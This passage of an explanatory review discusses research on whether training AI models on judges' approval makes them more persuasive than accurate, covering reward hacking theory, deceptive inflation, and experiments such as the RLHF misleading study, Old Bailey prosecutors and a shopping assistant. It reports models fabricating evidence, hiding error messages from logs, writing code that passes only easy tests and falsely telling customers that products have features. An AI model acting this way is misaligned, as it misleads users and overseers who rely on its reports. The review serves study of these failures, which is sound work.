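| No argument | 4.1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Argument against it | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Both arguments | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

An argument in favour made wrong answers look better and, surprisingly, right ones look worse. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues at length for the obvious. The rating gap between right and wrong answers shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on Social IQA and from 1.9 to 1.1 on CommonsenseQA, so raters were less able to tell them apart. Showing arguments both for and against did not restore this ability.

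Arguments in favour of an answer also swayed the 17 AI models that did the same task. Unlike people, the models rated right answers higher when given these arguments, but their ratings of wrong answers rose more, so the gap between the two shrank, as it did for people.

We can draw only limited conclusions about evidence from this. The arguments contained no new facts, and the "right" answer to a common-sense question is only the one most people would choose. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so different raters could account for some of the difference. And although the arguments made it harder for people to tell right answers from wrong ones, they still rated the wrong answers lower in every condition.

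### Training on citation preferences

Developers can train a model directly on people's citation preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which one should have a citation. They had 2,596 pairs after removing faulty items. People most often wanted citations for medical statements, which they chose over vaguely worded ones 76% of the time.

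Eleven AI models agreed with these choices only moderately, with the best at 62.7% and chance at 50%. The models seemed to have learned citation habits from Wikipedia. People chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed" 58.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the largest Llama model. Nearly all the models were also less likely than people to select sentences with numbers or personal names for citation, though a mistake in those can be serious and is often easy to check.

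Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half the pairs, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Agreement with people's choices on the remaining pairs rose by 9% to 12% for three models and fell slightly for the other two, including the largest Llama. Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't clear how much agreement was possible.

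The preferences in this dataset are mostly sensible, and a model that learned them would put citations where readers want them. But the human raters never saw a source, so this kind of training can teach a model which claims should have a citation, not whether the page it cites is correct.

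## Why choosing the most convincing answer may not choose the truest

Raters respond to citations, length and argument as well as to accuracy, but that doesn't by itself make training on their ratings harmful. A teacher who is slightly swayed by neat handwriting may still give the best marks to the best essays. The claim that such training makes an agent more persuasive without making it more accurate rests on four premises:

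1. Raters' approval depends on features that can change while accuracy stays the same, such as how authoritative a quotation sounds.
2. The agent can improve those features more cheaply than it can improve its accuracy.
3. Training is strong enough to find these improvements.
4. Nothing else in the process checks whether the answers are accurate.

If all four hold, approval will rise faster than accuracy. Suppose an agent gets 60% of questions right, and lay raters accept 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Training then improves only its wording and choice of quotations, until raters accept 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones.

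| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 600 |
| Right and accepted | 480 | 570 |
| Wrong and accepted | 120 | 340 |
| Accepted in total | 600 | 910 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 63% |

A developer who tracked only acceptance would see it rise from 60% to 91%, even though the agent's accuracy has not changed. A rater's acceptance is now weak evidence that an answer is right, because accepted answers are right only slightly more often than the agent's answers overall.

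### Errors that follow a pattern

When raters make random mistakes, such as misreading a quotation or clicking the wrong button, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons averages out most of the resulting noise. An agent can exploit only errors that follow a pattern. The best evidence for such a pattern is Li and Aral's finding that people trust the same text more when it includes links, though they studied ordinary readers rather than raters.

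*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that careful raters can also make systematic errors if they see only part of what happened. In its main example, an agent installs two pieces of software while a person reads the log. If the agent adds a command that hides error messages and the second installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it. A person who assumes the agent made no attempt will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and so will reward the agent for hiding the failure.

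Lang and colleagues give each sequence of events *s* a true value G(s). The rater sees only some of these events, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the sequence by its expected value under that belief, which they call G_obs(s). Ordinary training treats the rating as if it were the true value. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore favours the policy (the agent's way of behaving) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, which measures how good the agent's work looks to the rater. The rater's overestimation of a sequence is

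E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if its average overestimation is greater and it also looks better:

Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, so it covers behaviour an agent learns by trial and error. Lang and colleagues also define an opposite fault, overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to stop the rater from underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the best-looking policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not the best-looking, then the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same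 to the rater.

A rater who sees a quotation without the rest of its page is in a similar position to the person reading the log. If the next sentence on the page calls the quoted claim a myth, the rater misses it, just as the log's reader misses the hidden error message. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT, whose users rate answers without seeing the web pages that the model read. Their theorem describes a perfectly optimized agent, so it identifies the incentive but doesn't show how much that incentive would affect an actual training run.

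They also tried giving the training algorithm a correct model of what the rater could see and believed. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training chose a worse action every time, while the informed version found the best action in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the ratings could not be used to tell whether it had. Nor could ratings be used to tell a fair quotation from a selectively cut one if the two looked alike on the rater's screen.

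### Whether persuasion is cheaper than accuracy

An agent may become more convincing just by quoting a different sentence, but to become more accurate it has to know more or search better. Models also learn the form of good evidence quickly. Menick and colleagues trained Gopher on well-rated examples for just 60 steps, less than one full pass through the data, and it then copied quotations word for word about 75% of the time, even without the software that enforces exact quotation. Quoting exactly is good, but the model did not have to learn anything new about the world to do it.

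*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared how well honest and misleading tactics worked. AI models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and tried to persuade another AI model, acting as a juror, to convict. A judge model checked 8,800 of these exchanges for 42 tactics. After adjustment for the case and the experimental set-up, misrepresenting the evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics most closely associated with success. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success. A reward based only on the juror's belief does not distinguish legitimate tactics from misleading ones, so training can settle on whichever tactic the model finds most easily, and in this study it led to more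 fabrication.

An agent that answers questions can choose which answer to defend, unlike a prosecutor, who has to argue for conviction whatever the truth is. True claims usually have more and better evidence available. An agent can easily find a good source to quote for the earth's axial tilt if its answer is 23.4°, but will struggle to find one if its answer is 35°. For well-documented facts, being right is probably the easiest way to be convincing, provided that the agent cannot invent its sources. This advantage shrinks when the rater sees only one quotation and cannot weigh it against other pages, and it can disappear for popular misconceptions and advertising claims.

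### How much of a high score comes from truth

A simple formula gives the effect of choosing the highest-scoring answer. Suppose that each answer's score is S = T + P, where T reflects how true the answer is and P how persuasive it is. Both parts have an average of zero, vary from answer to answer independently of each other, and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If an answer scores *s*, the expected size of its truth part is

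E[T | S = s] = s × var(T) / (var(T) + var(P))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this result for a reward model whose score is the real quality of an answer plus independent noise. The table applies it to best-of-64 selection, where the highest score is on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

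| Standard deviation of T | Standard deviation of P | Share of a high score due to truth | Average T of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 1.05 |

The share also equals the square of the correlation between score and truth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is var(P)/var(T). A correlation of 0.89 gives the 80% in the table, and a correlation of 0.45 gives the 20%.

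Even when four-fifths of a high score comes from persuasiveness, the chosen answer is truer than average. Under these assumptions, persuasiveness greatly weakens the selection for truth but never reverses it. This is a serious objection to the idea that rewarding convincing answers makes an agent less accurate. Gao and colleagues point out that, under the same assumptions, real quality should always rise with the reward model's score, but in their experiments it didn't. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimized an agent against a smaller model, the large model's score for the agent's answers first rose and then fell. Either the noise did not have the simple form assumed in the formula, or the agent was exploiting the smaller model in some other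 way.

The result also depends on the assumption of independence. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and shows that, with normal distributions, optimizing the score still improves the true goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. If persuasiveness varies more than truth, the outcome depends on their correlation. When T has a standard deviation of 1 and P has a standard deviation of 2, selection makes answers less true if the correlation is below −0.5. This could happen if accurate answers need caveats and raters dislike caveats. If true claims tend to come with better evidence, the correlation is positive. At +0.5, the average T of the best of 64 answers is 1.77, compared with 1.05 under independence.

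The variances in the formula are measured across answers to the same question, because the reward model chooses among those answers. When an agent lacks the knowledge to answer a question, all 64 attempts may be wrong. T then hardly varies, and the reward model picks the most convincing wrong answer. Selection improves accuracy most on questions that the agent sometimes gets right.

### How hard training pushes

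Developers limit how far training can move an agent from its starting model, which may stop it from finding the most persuasive falsehoods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimate how far it is safe to go with a reward model trained on M comparisons. They find that the achievable gain in real reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

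where K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by only about 0.7, while best-of-64 selection alone uses a K of about 3.2. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of people, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

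Both studies measure the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. Training on more comparisons narrows that gap but does not make the judge more accurate. If lay raters consistently prefer a misleading quotation, a reward model trained on more data will predict that preference more accurately, and the agent can then satisfy it more reliably.

Ideally, a rating scheme would be safe however hard the agent was optimized against it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding this is. They call a proxy reward hackable if any policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In one example, a household robot has three rooms to clean, all equally important to its owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no plan that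 scores higher leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which would be better for the owner.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. If an agent can also choose at random between policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. To see why, suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and consider an agent that follows the best one with some probability and otherwise the worst. Any other policy scores the same as one such mixture on the proxy and one on the true reward. If it matches the mixture that follows the best policy 40% of the time on the proxy, but the 60% mixture on the true reward, then the 50% mixture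 scores higher than it on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well. However, if the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

By this standard, raters' approval is almost certainly a hackable proxy for accuracy, but so is nearly every other proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since a single trivial disagreement makes a proxy hackable, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the original policy, and counts it as reward hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the original. If the true reward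 is the agent's accuracy, the 60% agent's training would not count because its accuracy stayed the same, even though its accepted answers became much less reliable.

### Whether raters can allow for the agent's incentives

The premise that nothing else checks for accuracy is at most partly true of real systems. GopherCite could not easily invent quotations and learned partly from fact-checkers' verdicts, and some newer methods reward only answers that match a known correct one. But when a question has no known answer, the rater is the main check. GopherCite's raters knew the answers came from an untrustworthy model, so one might expect them to be skeptical.

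Economic theory suggests that even a perfectly rational judge can be persuaded. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a trial judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and chooses which investigation to conduct, but must report the result in full. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% if the investigation reveals the whole truth.

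The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Since 30% of defendants are guilty and 70% are innocent, the investigation incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of whom are innocent. The trial judge convicts all of them, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because an incriminating result makes guilt just as likely as innocence.

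An AI agent has more freedom than this prosecutor, since it can read the pages first and then leave out whatever hurts its case. But a rational rater would still limit how far it could persuade. Suppose the raters of the 60% agent insisted that at least 80% of accepted answers be right, as they were before training. The agent could then get at most 75 of every 100 answers accepted, made up of all 60 right ones and 15 wrong ones. It reaches 91% acceptance after training only because the raters have not adjusted to the change in the agent.

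The prosecutor's gain comes from the all-or-nothing verdict. Suppose raters instead stated the probability that each answer was right, and the agent's reward was proportional to that probability. If the raters were rational and knew how the agent chose its evidence, their stated probabilities would average 60%, whatever evidence it showed. The agent could raise its average reward only by getting more answers right. Lang and colleagues reach a similar result for a rater who reasons perfectly and knows the agent's policy, which they call an unrealistic case.

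### When rival sources bring out the truth

Competition might make up for what raters don't know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) test the common belief that rival parties will together bring out all the relevant information. The parties in their analysis can withhold information, but whatever they provide is verifiable.

They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is well informed and wary. For example, suppose a seller can prove how good a product is but stays silent. A wary buyer will assume the worst, so any seller whose product is better than that has a reason to prove it. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown and what the seller wants. If the decision-maker is less informed or less wary, competition does not generally guarantee that the truth comes out. But when the competing parties'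 interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and wariness, because each side wants to reveal what the other leaves out.

Lay raters usually know too little to judge answers well without competition between opposing sides, and the side-by-side comparisons used in training do not provide the right kind. The agent writes each answer without seeing the other, so it cannot use one to point out what the other omits. If both answers repeat the same misconception, comparing them will not help the rater notice it. Letting one side attack the other's evidence does not necessarily help either. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a court where opposed parties choose what evidence to disclose, and finds that adding cross-examination without suitable safeguards makes the court's decisions worse.

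### When rewarding convincing evidence raises accuracy

Suppose that raters choose between two answers from the same agent to one question. They pick the answer they would accept, and choose at random if they would accept both or neither. Let *q* be the agent's accuracy, *a* the share of right answers that raters accept, and *b* the share of wrong answers they accept. If the two answers are right or wrong independently of each other, the chosen answer is right with probability

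q + q(1 − q)(a − b)

For the 60% agent before training, this is 0.6 + 0.24 × 0.5, or 72%, so choosing the more convincing answer raises accuracy by 12 points. After the agent is trained to persuade, *a* − *b* is only 0.1, and the same procedure with the same raters gives 62.4%. Rewarding convincing evidence raises accuracy as long as raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones, but the benefit shrinks if training narrows that gap.

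The answers also have to differ. If the agent gives the same answer every time, or is always wrong about a subject, raters have no better answer to choose. Developers can vary the answers by drawing them from different sources, as they did for GopherCite. A right answer must also have evidence that the agent can find and a lay rater can follow, which is more likely for a date or a place name than for a disputed medical claim.

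Researchers have to keep measuring what raters accept as the agent changes. Menick and colleagues repeated their cycle of rating and training four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer explanations, so later reward models learned from the outputs of newer agents. Fresh ratings can correct a reward model that has begun to overrate one of the agent's tricks, but only if raters see through the trick. If they don't, they need to see more of the page or a rival answer written to expose what the agent left out. Alternatively, researchers could include some questions with known answers, which would show that *b* was rising.

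## Experiments that train models to convince a judge

Researchers can train a model to win a judge's approval on questions with known answers, then check whether its accuracy also rose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. They found that training made wrong answers more convincing and left accuracy roughly unchanged. Two years later, another team examined their code and found flaws that change what half of the experiment shows.

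### Reading passages and computer programs

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that got the most votes from human readers, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people, reading without a time limit, had decided which answer was right. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

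Both models had about 7 billion parameters and had first learned by imitation. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY answers and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. Its correlation with a rater's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two raters' verdicts.

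People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. A 5,000-token passage has nearly 4,000 words, so they could search it but not read it all. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

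| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had chosen between the two answers at random.

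About half of the reading model's answers were right, so the share of right answers that raters accepted exceeded the share of wrong answers they accepted by about 1 − 2 × (rate of mistaken verdicts). For the general reward model, this gap shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 4. With a gap that small, letting these raters choose the more convincing of two answers would have improved accuracy very little.

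Raters spent at least as much time checking answers after the model's training as before it, so carelessness does not explain their errors. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes both times. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training.

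The imitation-trained reading model already invented evidence before reinforcement learning, but often clumsily. One of its arguments began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After reinforcement learning, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. For a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and a rater commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support wrong answers, which misled even raters who went back to check.

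The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with true correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled raters much less often, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem.

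### The re-examination

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the study but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They found that during training on the reading task, the software cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o's answer was no.

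The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. When Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, and to argue for it.

These flaws remove the choice the experiment was meant to test, between becoming more accurate and more convincing. A model that was not given the relevant part of the story cannot become more accurate, so it can earn approval only by being convincing. A reward model that was not given the story either will not detect the errors.

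Fluri and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on access to the full story, and a reward that measured human preference was enough to produce it.

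This is good evidence that training on approval can raise accuracy when both the agent and its judge have the relevant text. It does not settle whether the training also makes the remaining mistakes more convincing. Fluri and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often raters would accept the 28% of answers that were still wrong. They tested whether accuracy fell as the reward rose, but Wen and colleagues' main finding requires only that people accept more wrong answers. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a small academic budget.

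The original team replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information, since a real rater with little time cannot check a long article either. They also defended the shortened stories as common practice among developers who lack the computing power for long texts. Fluri and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither feature. They add that judges in the earlier studies cited as a precedent also could not read the whole story, but had other information to test the arguments against. The reply fairly describes some rating work, but it narrows the claim to cases where neither the agent nor the judge has enough information to identify the right answer, which is a harsher condition than most developers would choose.

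The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But most descriptions were intact, and the raters could run the programs. The main weakness is that the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which clearly encourages programs that pass easy tests and fail hard ones. Training on real verdicts from programmers might have produced a milder version of the same fault, or a different one.

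### A prosecutor and a juror who could not see the evidence

In the Old Bailey study by Wei and colleagues, the agent had all the information it needed and the judge did not. The prosecutor, an open model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, received a numbered list of the real evidence in a historical case. It had three rounds to persuade a larger AI model, playing the juror, that the defendant was guilty. After each round the juror gave a probability of guilt. The prosecutor trained on 1,121 cases with the reward

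reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × format

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ is its belief after the third round, and the last term is a small bonus for laying out the response correctly. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn one started at 0.1 and had instructions to require overwhelming evidence.

On 100 new cases, training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's effect on the stubborn juror from 0.49 to 0.86, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 0.37 to 0.86. This juror started out 10% sure of guilt, and the trained prosecutors raised that to about 96% on average. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In one theft case, the prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist when the trials in the collection took place, between 1674 and 1913.

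The juror had almost no way to catch this, because it saw the charge and the prosecutor's arguments but not the list of evidence, and there was no defence lawyer. It was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true", so a juror following its instructions had to accept the video. The prosecutor was asked to be honest, but the reward did not enforce this.

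Making the juror harder to convince led the prosecutor to use false information more often. The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor did so in 73% of cases after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror was more reluctant to accept any evidence, good or bad, so the prosecutor in this experiment had to produce more of it, and inventing evidence carried no penalty.

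Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so Wei and colleagues tried penalizing dishonest ones. Another AI model, which could compare the prosecutor's claims with the real evidence, looked for 11 forbidden tactics, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. After 200 training steps, the prosecutors used about 55% fewer forbidden tactics and still moved the juror's belief 26% to 27% further than before training, though this gain was much smaller than without the penalty. Distortions of the evidence were harder to reduce than coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what probability to adopt.

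When the researchers listed the forbidden tactics in the prosecutor's instructions without adding a penalty, the model used 6% to 14% fewer at first, but soon returned to them as training went on.

Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutors whether claims the prosecutors had invented were facts about the case. Models from later in training wrongly accepted more of the same claims than earlier models did. The researchers then trained the models to recognize fabrications. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but their use of forbidden tactics barely fell. An agent can apparently recognize that a claim is false when asked, and still make the claim if doing so is rewarded.

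All of these results depend on AI models acting as juror and auditor. Reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 exchanges, but those exchanges came from prosecutors before training or after training with the penalty. None came from the prosecutors whose fabrications had multiplied.

### Political conversations with real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which people took the judge's place. Each of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models, which was instructed to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

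The persuasion training was a form of best-of-N selection. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose which to send. On two open Llama models, this increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. On commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

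By contrast, when the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not clearly change.

An AI model with web search scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 81% of the claims the models used to persuade people were accurate.

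A loss of two percentage points from persuasion training is small. Other comparisons in the study show larger ones:

- **Instructions to use facts and evidence.** These made models 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to be persuasive. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with these instructions and 78% with others.
- **Two versions of GPT-4o.** The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed how the training of the two versions differed, so this drop cannot be put down to training for persuasion.

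Persuasion and inaccuracy seem to be linked through the number of factual claims the AI makes. Across the different instructions, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and selecting replies with the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. A person in one of these conversations therefore saw about six or seven inaccurate claims and 15 accurate ones, compared with about one and five in an average conversation.

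The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims are more persuasive than accurate ones. It suggests that a model that must keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material. Two results from Hackenburg and colleagues fit this explanation. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found that conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also found that a large Llama model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts. The second test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

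If this explanation is right, a reward for convincing people can reduce accuracy simply because people respond to the amount of evidence and do not notice when its quality drops, even if they do not find falsehoods especially convincing. In Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations did about as well as supporting ones, which suggests that users of search agents may respond the same way.

Participants could question the AI and could probably look up its claims. But they had little reason to check anything, because they received a fixed fee and gave only their opinions on political issues, which have no answer key. The study therefore shows how training a model on changes of opinion affects its accuracy. That is a looser standard than a rater's judgment that the evidence supports an answer.

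### A shopping assistant that learned to say yes

Shopping provides a clearer test, since a product either has the feature that a customer needs or lacks it. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an assistant saw a table of features for three products, while the customer saw at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. Another AI model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, so despite the label RLHF no person took part in the training. The researchers scored the result of each purchase as follows:

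- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product was suitable

When the assistant trained on ratings given immediately after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of their purchases fell below zero.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined what the trained assistants told customers. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The table gives the share of conversations in which an assistant based on Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

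| What the assistant's own information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After the training, the assistant said yes in most cases, whatever its information showed. To find out whether it had become confused, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and measured the probability *p* that it gave to each statement being true. They compared this with *y*, which is 1 if it told the customer that the statement was true and 0 if it denied it:

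Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

The index is 0 when the assistant's claims follow its beliefs exactly, or exactly reverse them as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the claims are unrelated to the beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The assistant mostly kept its knowledge of the products but stopped reporting it faithfully, whereas the Old Bailey prosecutors became worse at recognizing what they had made up.

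The training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more harmful to customers. It lowered their scores on the scale of purchase value by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than any other misleading tactic in the study. These figures are less reliable than those in the table because an AI model identified the paltering, and people who tried the same kind of labelling hardly agreed with one another. On two other sets of questions, one about politics and the other mostly requests for recommendations or expert advice, misleading tactics of all kinds increased by only about 4 to 10 points.

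The *RLHS* experiments reversed the damage by letting the simulated customer learn, before giving its rating, whether the product it had bought met its requirement. With this hindsight, training raised both satisfaction and the real value of purchases.

Liang and colleagues then tested both assistants on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, participants gave almost equal ratings to the assistant trained on immediate ratings (3.74 out of 5) and the one trained with hindsight (3.69). After they learned what they had bought, they rated the first assistant 2.65 and the second 3.71. Purchases made with the first assistant had an average value of −0.16, and participants regretted their decision 64% of the time. With the second, the average value was 0.43 and participants regretted their decision 23% of the time. Like the simulated customer, they could not tell from the conversation which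 assistant had served them well.

Neither *RLHS* nor *Machine Bullshit* seems to have been independently replicated. *Machine Bullshit* tested assistants trained for *RLHS*, so the two papers are closer to one experiment than two. The models were small, and when customers could see only the price, their only other evidence was the assistant's word.

### Could the judge check the claim?

The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether training on a judge's approval harms accuracy, but differences in what the judge could check during training explain much of the conflict.

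| Experiment | What the judge could check during training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Nothing, because the reward model never saw the story | Accuracy flat, more wrong answers accepted |
| Fluri and colleagues, reading | The argument against the full story | Accuracy up by 23 points |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Whether the program passed two easy tests | Accuracy flat, more wrong programs accepted |
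| Wei and colleagues, juror alone | Nothing, and it had instructions to trust the evidence | Six times as many fabrications |
| Wei and colleagues, with penalty | A second model compared claims with the real evidence | Forbidden tactics down by more than half |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing, because the reward model predicted only changes of opinion | Accurate claims down by 2 points |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate rating | At most the price | False claims much more common |
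| Liang and colleagues, with hindsight | Whether the product met the requirement | Better purchases |

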